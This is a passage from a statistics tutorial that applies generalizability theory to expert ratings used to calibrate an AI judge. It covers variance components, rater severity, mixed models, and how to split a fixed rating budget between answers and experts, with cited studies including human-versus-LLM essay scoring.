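2. For experts, do the same with the experts' averages and multiply by the number of answers: 5 × (0.6² + 0² + 0.6²) = 3.6.
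3. For the remainder, add up the squared distances of all 15 scores from the overall average, which comes to 18, and subtract the other two sums: 18 − 12 − 3.6 = 2.4.

Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. The degrees of freedom are the number of answers minus one for answers, the number of experts minus one for experts, and the product of these two numbers for the remainder. The mean squares are 12 / 4 = 3.0 for answers, 3.6 / 2 = 1.8 for experts and 2.4 / 8 = 0.3 for the remainder.

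The mean squares for answers and experts are not yet variance components, because they also contain noise. Even if all five answers were equally good, their averages would differ a little by chance. With $n_i$ items and $n_e$ experts, the expected values are:

$$E(MS_{\text{items}}) = \sigma^2_{\text{rest}} + n_e\,\sigma^2_i$$

$$E(MS_{\text{experts}}) = \sigma^2_{\text{rest}} + n_i\,\sigma^2_e$$

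$$E(MS_{\text{rest}}) = \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$$

Solving with the observed mean squares gives a remainder of 0.3, a true-score variance of (3.0 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.9 and a severity variance of (1.8 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.3. For a single expert, the generalizability coefficient is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75 and the dependability coefficient is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. A real study would need far more than five answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

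### Why experts need to rate some items twice

The model has four components, but the calculation gives only three. When each expert rates each answer once, the remainder combines stable disagreement and momentary inconsistency. In the invented project, the remainder would be 0.40. The scores would look the same whether all of it came from stable disagreement or all from momentary inconsistency.

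The team can separate stable disagreement from momentary inconsistency only by having experts rate some answers again. An expert's stable opinion of an answer affects both ratings equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The variance of that difference is twice the momentary inconsistency, because each rating has its own. Suppose the squared differences average 0.30 after the team removes any overall shift in the expert's scores between the two rounds. The momentary inconsistency is then half of that, 0.15, and subtracting it from the remainder of 0.40 leaves 0.25 for stable disagreement.

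This also explains how experts can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. Two ratings by the same expert share the answer's true score and the expert's lasting opinion of the answer, so their expected correlation is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{ie}}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{ie} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}} = \frac{0.50 + 0.25}{0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15} = 0.83$$

Ratings by two different experts share only the true score, which gives 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56. An expert's lasting opinion counts as error here, but as agreement when the same expert rates an item twice.

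A high self-agreement figure is therefore poor evidence that an expert's scores are close to the true scores. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this difficulty "the problem of one". When a study includes only one expert, one essay topic or one of anything else that could have varied, the peculiarities of that single case are counted as part of the true score. In his invented example, an essay test has two types of topic but only one topic of each type. The coefficient should be 0.78, but an analysis that treats the two topics as the only ones of interest gives 0.92.

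Brennan notes that an extra study that varies the missing condition helps, and that it can be smaller than the main one. The team's experts can therefore rate just a subset of the calibration set twice, provided it is a fair sample of the answers. More data of the same kind doesn't help. If one expert rated ten thousand answers twice, the correlation would still be about 0.83. Averaging the self-agreement of ten experts wouldn't help either, since each figure contains the same mistake.

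### Incomplete data and negative estimates

The simple form of the mean-square method needs a complete table, but real calibration data usually have gaps. For example, *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* reports that UK exam boards check their examiners with a mixture of double and multiple marking, in which different examiners overlap on different candidates. This design is neither crossed nor nested, so the standard method has to be adapted.

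The usual solution is a mixed model. It treats the item effects and expert effects as random draws from normal distributions, and looks for the variances that make the observed scores most probable. The most common version, restricted maximum likelihood, also allows for the fact that the overall average is itself an estimate. NCME demonstrates the method in the programming language R, with the `lme4` package. For items and experts the command is one line:

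```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | expert), data = ratings)
```

The data need one row per rating, with no row for an item that an expert didn't rate. If some experts rated some items twice, adding `(1 | item:expert)` to the formula separates stable disagreement between experts from an expert's inconsistency when rating the same item again.

A mixed model can't make up for a lack of overlap. If Expert 1 rates only the first hundred answers and Expert 2 only the next hundred, a lower average for the first hundred could mean weaker answers or a stricter expert. Shared items need to link the experts, either directly or through a chain of other experts. It is also best to assign items at random. If the hardest answers always go to the same expert, the estimate of that expert's severity will depend heavily on a few shared items.

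An estimated variance sometimes comes out negative, although a true variance can't be. In the table of five answers, the estimated variance for severity would be negative if the mean square for experts were below the remainder's mean square of 0.3. This can easily happen by chance when the true component is small. NCME notes that researchers often set such estimates to zero before calculating coefficients, and that a larger sample may solve the problem. Mixed-model software usually doesn't allow negative variances and reports zero instead. In either case, zero means that the component was too small to detect with these experts and items, not that all acceptable experts are equally strict. A large negative estimate is more worrying, and the team should check the data for errors and the model for a missing source of variation.

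### Ordered categories and yes/no labels

So far the calculations have treated the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible when the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. It is harder to justify with a three-point scale, or when nearly all the scores are 4 or 5.

The alternative is a threshold model. It assumes that experts perceive quality on a continuous scale, $\eta$, and that each expert has cut-off points, $\tau_k$, for giving a score of at least $k$:

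$$P(X_{ie} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta_{ie} - \tau_k)}}$$

Suppose the perceived quality of an answer is 1.0. An expert whose cut-off for a 4 is 0 will give it at least a 4 with probability 0.73. For an expert whose cut-off is 1.5, the probability is 0.38. If an expert is reluctant to give high scores, this therefore shows up in their cut-offs and can't be mistaken for a low opinion of the answer.

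The threshold model takes more work, and its components describe the hidden quality scale rather than the scores the team will use. Its coefficients therefore can't be compared with those in the rest of the project. The team can reasonably report the ordinary analysis and run the threshold model as a check. If both lead to the same decision, the spacing of the scale probably doesn't matter much.

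Yes/no labels bring a different difficulty, because they are always noisy for borderline answers. If an expert drawn at random would accept an answer with probability $P$, a single verdict has a variance of $P(1 - P)$, which is 0.09 when $P$ is 0.9 and 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5. Suppose half the answers have a $P$ of 0.9 and the other half a $P$ of 0.5. The variance between answers is 0.04 and the average noise is 0.17, so a single verdict has a reliability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.17) = 0.19. If the second half were clearly bad answers, with a $P$ of 0.1, the reliability would be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64.

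The team can run the ordinary analysis on zeros and ones, but the results apply only to data with a similar mix of yes and no answers. A logistic mixed model avoids treating the labels as measurements by modeling the log-odds of a yes. But its reliability coefficients describe a hidden scale, and will usually be higher than the reliability of the actual verdicts.

### A G-study of classroom observers

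Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, used generalizability theory to test a scoring system for mathematics lessons. They chose eight middle school teachers with different levels of mathematical knowledge and took three videotaped lessons from each. Ten graduate students and former teachers trained for two days, and the nine who passed a certification test scored all 24 lessons in 7.5-minute segments, giving each segment 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. The researchers combined the segment scores into lesson scores.

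The study was meant to measure teachers, so the true score is a teacher's average over all lessons and raters, and differences between lessons by the same teacher count as error. The table shows the percentage of variance from each source for every criterion of "richness" (the depth of the mathematics in a lesson). The last three rows come from the other two parts of the system, teachers' errors and students' participation.

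| Criterion | Teachers | Lessons within teachers | Raters | Teacher by rater | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | 1.0 | 20.2 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Multiple solution methods | 34.6 | 28.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 34.8 |
| Explanations | 22.0 | 12.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 36.0 |
| Developing generalizations | 0.0 | 23.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 55.3 |
| Mathematical language | 41.6 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 32.8 |
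| Richness, average of the five | 42.5 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 33.0 |
| Richness, single overall score | 45.7 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 34.3 |
| Major errors | 13.1 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 64.0 |
| Errors, average | 31.9 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 39.8 |
| Participation, average | 32.8 | 7.2 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Percent agreement would have ranked the criteria very differently. Raters agreed 69% of the time on representations and only 55% on mathematical language. But mathematical language was the best single criterion of richness, with 42% of its variance between teachers, compared with 1% for representations. The two criteria with the highest agreement, major errors (85%) and developing generalizations (83%), also did little to distinguish between teachers. Hill and colleagues think this is because both were rare, so raters mostly agreed that they were absent.

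Hill and colleagues also used the components to choose different remedies. They dropped representations, which raters had found hard to score, and rewrote the criterion for generalizations. Explanations had an unusually large rater component, and interviews confirmed that raters understood the criterion in different ways, so the team changed the rater training.

For the richness average with one rater and one lesson, the generalizability coefficient is the teacher share divided by the sum of all the shares except the rater's: 42.5 / (42.5 + 10.5 + 7.8 + 33.0) = 0.45. If the purpose were to score individual lessons, as the invented project scores individual answers, the same ratings would give a coefficient of 0.57, because the lesson variance would also count as true variance.

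Rater severity hardly affects the richness scores but strongly affects the participation scores, where raters account for 29% of the variance. With two raters and three lessons per teacher, the participation scores have a coefficient of 0.81 for ranking teachers but only 0.60 for judging them against a fixed standard. Hill and colleagues could measure severity because every rater scored every lesson. When school principals rate only the teachers at their own school, nobody can tell whether low scores come from a strict principal or a weak group of teachers.

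Eight teachers are a small sample, so the percentages are rough. Choosing teachers with different levels of knowledge probably also made the teacher share larger than it would be in an ordinary school district. The study is better evidence that agreement and reliability can differ than of any component's exact size.

### Human and AI essay raters

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) included AI models among the raters. Thirty US college students learning Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies for a practice version of the AP Chinese exam, which high school students take for college credit. Two trained AP examiners and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models received the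 official rubric and sample answers for each score.

Because students, tasks and raters all vary, there are seven components. These are the estimates for the overall score:

| Component | Story, human | Story, AI | Email, human | Email, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Tasks | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Raters | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
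| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task by rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

(Song and colleagues replaced negative estimates with zero. Their text gives 0.013 instead of 0.037 for AI story tasks, but the coefficients below don't depend on that figure.)

The AI models differed less than the humans in overall severity, but their remainder was more than four times as large, so they disagreed much more about which texts were good. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI models.

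Those coefficients are for measuring students. The invented project is closer to scoring one text on a given task. For that, the correlation between two human raters was 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails, and between two AI models it was 0.54 and 0.65. For predicting how well a student would do on another task of the same type, the human figures fall to 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails, and the AI figures fall to 0.39 and 0.29.

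The AI components in this comparison describe differences between seven models of very different quality, the oldest from 2022. Newer models may well agree with each other more. Most projects use only one judge, so the comparison is weaker evidence about any particular judge than it may seem. Measuring a judge's own inconsistency requires a separate study with repeated runs.

The estimate of human severity is also uncertain because it comes from only two examiners. The second examiner scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.31 to 0.55 points on average, but another pair might have had no gap or one twice as large.

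### How uncertain the components are

Most calibration studies include many items but only two or three experts. Their estimates of the true-score component are usually fairly reliable, since every item contributes to them, but their estimates of severity are not, because each expert provides only one example of how strict an expert can be.

As a rough illustration, suppose experts' severities follow a normal distribution and each expert rates so many items that chance hardly affects their average. If the estimated severity variance is 0.10, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows.

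| Number of experts | 95% interval for a severity estimate of 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 to about 100 |
| 3 | 0.03 to about 4 |
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.33 |

The upper limits for two and three experts are too large to be meaningful on a five-point scale, so data from that few experts put no useful upper limit on how much experts in general differ in severity.

Jiang, Raymond and colleagues (2022), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Confidence Interval Methods for Generalizability Coefficient*, found that the intervals can also be misleading. They simulated studies with three or five raters and calculated a 95% interval for each component. The intervals for differences between the people being rated contained the true value about 94% of the time, but those for rater severity did so only 82% of the time. Adding more people or test questions didn't improve the severity intervals, and sometimes made them less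 accurate.

The parametric bootstrap worked best of the four methods that Jiang and colleagues compared. It fits the mixed model to the real data, uses the fitted model to generate hundreds of artificial datasets, and fits the model again to each one. The spread of the results shows how much the components and coefficients could vary by chance. The bootstrap's intervals were accurate for coefficients based on continuous scores, even with two raters, but their coverage fell to 81% for ordered scores in a nested design.

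The coefficient for ranking is safer than the coefficient for level because severity doesn't affect it. If three experts each rated 100 answers in the invented project and the estimate for a single expert was 0.56, the 95% interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.66. Even this interval assumes that the three experts are typical of the wider pool. If one of them has an unusual view of what makes a good answer, two of the three pairs will disagree more than most experts would. The team can check for this by leaving out each expert in turn and recalculating the coefficient. If it changes a lot, it reflects who was on the panel as much as the task, and only adding more experts can resolve the uncertainty.

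## Choose the facets and size the calibration set

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between paying for more experts and paying for more answers. The right choice depends on the conclusion the team wants to draw, so it should write that conclusion down before collecting any ratings. In the invented project, the conclusion might be "The judge can grade the answers our system gives to users over the next year."

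### Choosing what to vary

The team then lists everything about the study that could have been different and asks, for each item, whether the conclusion should still hold if that item changed. The test in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by AI models, is whether the researcher would consider the other conditions equally acceptable. If a different expert would have been just as acceptable, the study needs several experts.

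| Facet | Must the conclusion survive a change? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Yes, others of the same standard would do | Uses several experts |
| Occasion | Yes, an expert's mood on one day shouldn't matter | Spreads the rating over several days and repeats some of it |
| Topic | Yes, users ask about many subjects | Samples answers from all of them |
| System that wrote the answer | Yes, if an update is likely within the year | Includes answers from more than one version |
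| Rubric line | No, if the rubric is final | Keeps every line as it is |

It is easy to forget that the answering system is a facet. If every calibration answer comes from the current version and the next version writes answers twice as long, the team has no evidence about how the judge handles answers of that length.

The team also has to decide whether it is measuring individual responses or whole systems. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate responses from 25 AI models on qualities such as caution and verbosity. Agreement on single responses was low, with an ICC between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the quality. The average for each model, based on a median of 37 ratings, had a reliability between 0.31 and 0.62. Differences between answers from the same system count as error only if the team wants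 to measure systems, as with differences between a teacher's lessons in Hill and colleagues' study.

### Where a constant facet hides

Brennan's "problem of one" concerns a constant facet whose effect is mixed into the true-score component. If the facet's one condition instead shifts all scores equally, the shift goes into the overall average, and if it affects particular experts, the effect goes into the expert component.

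Suppose each expert in the invented project rates all their answers in one sitting. Some of them are in a strict mood that day. The severity variance of 0.10 then contains both lasting severity and mood:

$$\sigma^2_{e\,(\text{one sitting})} = \sigma^2_{e\,(\text{lasting})} + \sigma^2_{e\,(\text{day})} = 0.07 + 0.03$$

The split into 0.07 and 0.03 is made up, and the team couldn't estimate the real split from a single sitting. But if each expert spread the same ratings over four separate days, their moods would partly cancel and the severity variance would drop to 0.07 + 0.03 / 4 ≈ 0.078.

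The judge itself is often the constant facet. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check short science answers against ten-point checklists, using a single prompt. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes/no scores, was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. The coefficient measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. With only one judge and one prompt, the judge's errors were mixed into the components for answers and checklist points, and no formula could separate them.

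### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for others that the team could have used. It is fixed if only those conditions matter. The same three experts can be either. If they are a permanent panel whose average is the official score, their lasting opinions are part of what the team wants to measure, and only momentary inconsistency is error. For the average of the three, the coefficient is

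$$\frac{0.50 + 0.25/3}{0.50 + 0.25/3 + 0.15/3} = 0.92$$

If the experts stand for a wider pool, the figure is the 0.79 calculated earlier. The 0.92 is also correct, but only for conclusions about these particular experts, so quoting it would be misleading if they were chosen because they happened to be free that month. A facet is fixed when the conclusion needs only the conditions studied. Being able to include only one condition is not a reason to treat the facet as fixed.

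The choice of pool can matter as much as the choice between fixed and random. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine AI judges score 42 AI systems on several benchmarks. Some judges consistently favored particular systems, and more questions can't average out that kind of preference. With a single judge, the reliability of the system scores therefore approaches a limit as the number of questions grows:

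$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems. On MT-Bench the limit was 0.60 when the pool included all nine judges, and 0.80 when Anand left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. A coefficient for human experts also depends on the pool, so it means little until the team says who would have counted as an expert.

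### Crossed, nested and linked designs

Suppose the team has six experts and 200 answers, and can pay for three ratings per answer. A fully crossed design would take 1,200 ratings, twice what the team can pay for. If the team instead split the experts into two panels of three and gave each panel 100 answers, the panels would typically differ in severity by about 0.26 points, and without shared answers the team couldn't correct for the gap.

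A linked design avoids this without requiring more ratings. The team divides the answers at random into six batches of about 33 and rotates the experts A to F through them: ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF, EFA, FAB. Each expert still rates about 100 answers. A and B share two batches, A and C share one, and A and D share none, but they are linked through the other four experts. A mixed model or a many-facet Rasch model can use these links to estimate every expert's severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch model to hate speech, putting raters' severity and the comments they rated on a common scale.

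How much overlap is enough? If two experts share $n$ answers, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.40}{n}}$$

With 10 shared answers this is 0.28 points, with 33 it is 0.16 and with 67 it is 0.11. Two experts drawn at random typically differ by 0.45 points, so a typical gap would be barely detectable with 10 shared answers but fairly clear with about 30. Errors add up along a chain of experts, so a few experts who each share answers with many others are better than a long line of pairs. Repeating some shared answers in later rounds also helps the team notice when an expert's scoring changes.

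*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used both arrangements to study how professional translators rate machine translation. For English to German, seven translators rotated through seven batches as described above. For English to Chinese, six translators worked in two separate groups of three. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and tested several corrections for differences between raters. Standardizing each rater's scores helped most when the simulated study was poorly designed, such as when it assigned translations to raters without regard to which system had produced them. Standardizing assumes that every rater saw equally good material, which is another reason to assign items at random.

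### Spending 600 ratings

A D-study can now compare ways of spending the budget. Suppose the team wants the average score of all its answers, for instance to report how good the system is. If $n_e$ experts each rate the same $n_i$ answers, the variance of that average is

$$\sigma^2(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_e} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ie} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_i\, n_e}$$

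With 200 answers and three experts, this is 0.0025 + 0.0333 + 0.0007 = 0.0365, so the standard error is 0.19. With 100 answers and six experts, it is 0.0050 + 0.0167 + 0.0007 = 0.0224, and the standard error is 0.15. Severity accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the first design. If those three experts rated ten thousand answers each, the standard error would still be 0.18. (For a fixed panel the severity term drops out, and the 200 answers give a standard error of 0.06.)

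Other purposes favor other splits. The table compares five ways of spending 600 ratings when every expert rates every answer.

| Answers × experts | Standard error of the average score | Generalizability coefficient for ranking answers | 95% margin for the judge's correlation with true scores | Standard error of the difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | ±0.07 | 0.07 |
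| 300 × 2 | 0.23 | 0.71 | ±0.07 | 0.08 |
| 200 × 3 | 0.19 | 0.79 | ±0.08 | 0.09 |
| 100 × 6 | 0.15 | 0.88 | ±0.09 | 0.11 |
| 50 × 12 | 0.14 | 0.94 | ±0.12 | 0.15 |

Ranking works better with more experts per answer, because each answer's place depends on its own few ratings. But the team often can't choose how many experts rate each answer. If it has to rank 200 particular answers and has 600 ratings, each answer gets three.

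A correlation favors more answers, because each answer contributes one point to the scatter plot. The standard error of a correlation $r$ is roughly $(1 - r^2)/\sqrt{n_i - 1}$. The table assumes that the judge's scores correlate at 0.80 with the true scores, and it rescales the margin to allow for noise in the expert averages. It also treats the amount of that noise as known. With one rating per answer the team couldn't estimate it, so at least a good part of the set needs two. (The same goes for PRMSE, a measure of how well the judge's scores predict true scores, which needs enough double-scored answers.)

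When a team correlates human and AI ratings, each data point has to be one of the things the team is measuring. Contreras had 906 human ratings but only 25 models to correlate. For one quality, responsiveness, human and AI ratings correlated at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.86. More raters per response would have done little to narrow that interval.

Adding questions is also the better choice for comparing two systems, provided that the same expert rates both systems' answers to a question, so that the expert's severity cancels. The table assumes that the two answers to a question share half of their true-score variance, since some questions are harder than others. With 300 questions and one expert, the standard error is then 0.07. If three experts rated one system's 300 answers and three others rated the other's, it would be 0.27. In practice, Riley and colleagues found that a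 repeated study was far more likely to give the same ranking when one translator rated every system's version of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the probability compared with assigning translations freely. They also got more stable rankings from one rating each on more documents than from two ratings each on half as many.

A single expert is still risky for this comparison because an expert who likes one system's style will favor it on every question, like Anand's judges. The team should spread the questions over several experts and have each expert rate both answers to each question they are assigned.

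This is possible because the number of experts and the number of ratings per answer are separate choices. In the linked design, six experts take part, but each of the 200 answers gets only three ratings. The standard error of the average score is then √(0.50/200 + 0.10/6 + 0.40/600) = 0.14, which is lower than in either of the first two designs. But the ranking of answers now depends on how well the team can correct for the experts' severity.

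Experts also need training, which adds to the cost of each one. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends pricing every facet and finding the best design for each budget. Suppose training an expert costs as much as 50 ratings. Training three experts and having each rate the same 200 answers then costs as much as 750 ratings and gives a standard error of 0.19. For the same money, six experts could each rate 75 answers, which would lower the standard error to 0.16. Ten experts could each rate only 25 answers, and the standard error would be 0.18.

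These calculations all depend on the variance components, so the team needs rough estimates of them before it spends most of its budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot for choosing AI judges, and the same approach works for experts. Having every available expert rate the same thirty answers would show whether severity or disagreement about particular answers is the bigger problem, although the estimate of severity will be rough if only a few experts take part.

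### Experiments on items against raters

Several recent studies have tested the tradeoff by simulation, and they seem at first to contradict Riley and colleagues. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings so that an evaluation can reliably detect which of two AI models is better. They used datasets in which several people had sorted each item into categories, such as toxic and not toxic. The simulations, which Korn and Welty (2026) describe in *Building better AI benchmarks*, covered totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

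The best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Adding items helped more when the models only had to match the majority label, while adding raters per item helped more when they had to match the full spread of opinion. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few. For every dataset, at least one measure gave a reliable comparison with no more than 1,000 ratings, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. The 1,000 figure comes from whichever measure did best on each dataset, so a team that has already settled on its measure may need more ratings.

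Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, did similar work on rating scales. When they compared models by mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the human average), many raters per item worked best, sometimes as many as 100. With 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the humans, adding items helped more than adding raters.

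The difference arises because absolute errors can't be negative, so noise in the human averages doesn't cancel across items. The noise raises both models' errors and makes a small gap between them harder to see. Counting wins removes most of that noise, because a small change in an item's average rarely changes which model is closer to it. Riley and colleagues compared average scores, where noise does cancel, so it makes sense that they favored more items.

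Neither result transfers directly to a judge. In Homan and colleagues' simulation, the models also gave one response per rater, so raising the number of raters averaged out the models' noise as well as the humans'. The worse model was the better one with random errors added, whereas a real judge is likely to repeat the same kinds of mistake.

Homan and colleagues also treated ratings of different items as independent, as if each person had rated only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had scored for safety, and a set of social media comments that different groups had rated in batches of 20. They compared two models, one of which they made worse by randomly changing between 10% and 40% of its responses. With 30% of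 responses changed, they needed 500 ratings of the comments to detect the difference in accuracy if they ignored the batches, and 2,500 if they took them into account. For mean absolute error, they needed 500 and 1,000. Severity has the same effect in the D-study above, because ratings from the same few people contain less information than the same number of independent ratings.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tests predictions of how a panel will label items in three collections of conversations labeled for emotion. A second extra label on the same item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In a budget simulation, spreading labels evenly over items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 cases, and the difference was significant in 14. Two or three experts per answer therefore seems a reasonable default for a calibration set that must cover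 many topics. A team that wants its judge to predict the spread of opinion should plan for ten or more experts per answer, at least on part of the set.

### The range of the items

The correlation between two experts depends on the answers they rate as well as on the experts. In the invented project it is 0.56, with a true-score variance of 0.50. Suppose the team calibrates only on answers from its best system, which vary less, so that the true-score variance is halved. The correlation becomes

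$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.40} = 0.38$$

A single expert's score still misses the true score by about 0.7 points. If the team instead picks mostly excellent and terrible answers, which doubles the true-score variance to 1.00, the correlation rises to 0.71. A judge's correlation with the experts changes in the same way.

In Zhu's simulations, with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when all the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when they varied widely. Anand saw the same effect with AI systems. Differences between systems accounted for 34% of the variance in one set of pairwise comparisons when the systems included models from 2023, but only 20% without those older models.

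So a correlation from one set of answers is a poor guide to the correlation on another unless the spread is similar. The team should report the true-score variance and the typical error in points next to every correlation. It can also predict the correlation on the answers it plans to grade by putting their variance into the formula above. The prediction assumes that experts are equally noisy at every level of quality, which is only roughly true. Homan and colleagues note that in one large set of toxicity ratings, people agreed more about comments at either extreme.

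### Selecting the items

The safest default is to choose answers at random from those the judge will grade, because the calibration set then has about the same mix of answers without any correction. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If the judge has given 1,000 of 5,000 answers a low score, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 low-scoring answers.

Stratified selection divides the answers into groups and draws from each. Contreras, for example, chose 300 of 2,500 responses for human rating by the family of the model, the quality being tested, and whether AI judges had put the response in the bottom, middle or top third. In the invented project, the team could draw 100 answers from the 1,000 with low scores and 100 from the other 4,000. Suppose the experts give the low group an average of 2.0 and the high group 3.5. The plain average of the sample is 2.75, which is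 too low because the sample contains too many bad answers. The team can correct this by dividing each score by the answer's probability of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\bar{x}_w = \frac{\sum_i x_i / \pi_i}{\sum_i 1 / \pi_i}$$

The sampling probabilities are 100 / 1,000 = 0.1 for the low group and 100 / 4,000 = 0.025 for the high group. Each low-group answer therefore counts 10 times and each high-group answer 40 times, which gives a weighted average of 3.2. Agreement figures need the same weights. Without them, the correlation between two experts in this sample would be about 0.64 instead of 0.56, because the sample is more varied than the full set of answers.

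Reweighting works only if the team records the selection probabilities and gives every answer some chance of selection. If the team never checks answers that the judge scored 5, reweighting cannot account for any bad ones among them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses a version of this procedure. For one dataset, it draws equal numbers from every group and keeps the selection probabilities. For another, it requires at least two labeled texts per group, the minimum for estimating how much a group varies. Each larger sample contains the smaller ones, so a team using this design could start with a small set and extend it without wasting any ratings.

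In the 200-answer design, stratifying would hardly make the average score more precise, because it would reduce only the first term of the variance, which is already tiny. The team also should not drop answers because experts disagreed about them, since that would make both the experts and the judge look better than they are.

### Items near a pass mark

If the team releases every answer with a true score of 4 or more, it learns almost nothing about the judge's decisions from an answer at 1.5. Answers near 4 are the most informative, but also the hardest to decide. With three experts, the average misses the true score by about 0.41 points. It would wrongly pass an answer with a true score of 3.2 only about 3% of the time, but would wrongly fail one at 4.5 about 11% of the time and one at 4.1 about 40% of the time.

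Doubling the number of experts reduces the 11% to 4%, but the 40% only to 36%. Extra ratings therefore help most with answers fairly close to the mark. Very close answers stay uncertain, but errors there usually matter less.

Zhu's judge shows the same pattern. Its decisions matched the correct ones 96% of the time when answers needed four checklist points to pass, but 90% when they needed six, probably because more answers lay near that mark. Generalizability theory's index for pass marks, $\Phi(\lambda)$, isn't the probability of a correct decision. For a pass mark of six, it was only 0.54 even for verdicts without any errors.

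A set with most of its items near the pass mark will also produce low correlations. If the true scores are spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, the experts' scores in the invented project would correlate at only 0.17. Instead of the correlation, the team should report how often the judge and the experts make the same decision for such a set, weighted to represent the full collection.

### Designs for different purposes

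The overlap figures in this table follow from the invented project's variance components, so a team with more consistent experts could use less overlap.

| Purpose | Facets to vary | Minimum overlap | Sign that the design has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of many answers | Experts, days, topics | About 30 shared answers between linked experts | Leaving out one expert shifts the average by more than the team can tolerate |
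| Ranking answers | Experts, days | Every expert rates every answer, or linked batches with about 30 shared answers | The top answers mostly went to the lenient experts |
| Judge's correlation with experts | Topics, answering systems, experts | Two experts per answer on a large random part of the set | The interval includes both good and useless judges, or a few extreme answers produce most of the correlation |
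| Comparing two systems | Questions, experts | The same expert rates both answers to a question | The winner depends on which expert did the rating |
| Pass or fail decisions | Answers on both sides of the mark, experts | Two experts per answer, and more for answers fairly close to the mark | Few answers lie near the mark, or nobody recorded the selection probabilities |
| Predicting the spread of opinion | Experts from every relevant group | Ten or more experts per answer | The shares change noticeably when half of the experts are left out |

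## Work out the highest agreement a judge could reach

Even a perfect judge can't fully agree with expert labels, because the labels contain the experts' errors. Once the team has its variance components, it can calculate the ceiling, which is the highest agreement a perfect judge could reach. It can also calculate the human-like level, which is the agreement to expect from a judge that errs as much as one expert. Neither calculation requires any scores from the judge, so the team can do both before the judge has scored anything.

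*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives both figures for essay scoring. The derivation uses classical test theory, which has a single error term, but it works just as well with the components from a G-study.

### A judge that makes no errors

Suppose the judge gives every answer its true score. The reference label is the average of three experts' scores, so it equals the true score plus the average of the experts' errors. If those errors are unrelated to the true scores, the judge and the label share only the true score, and their covariance is the true-score variance, $\sigma^2_i$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

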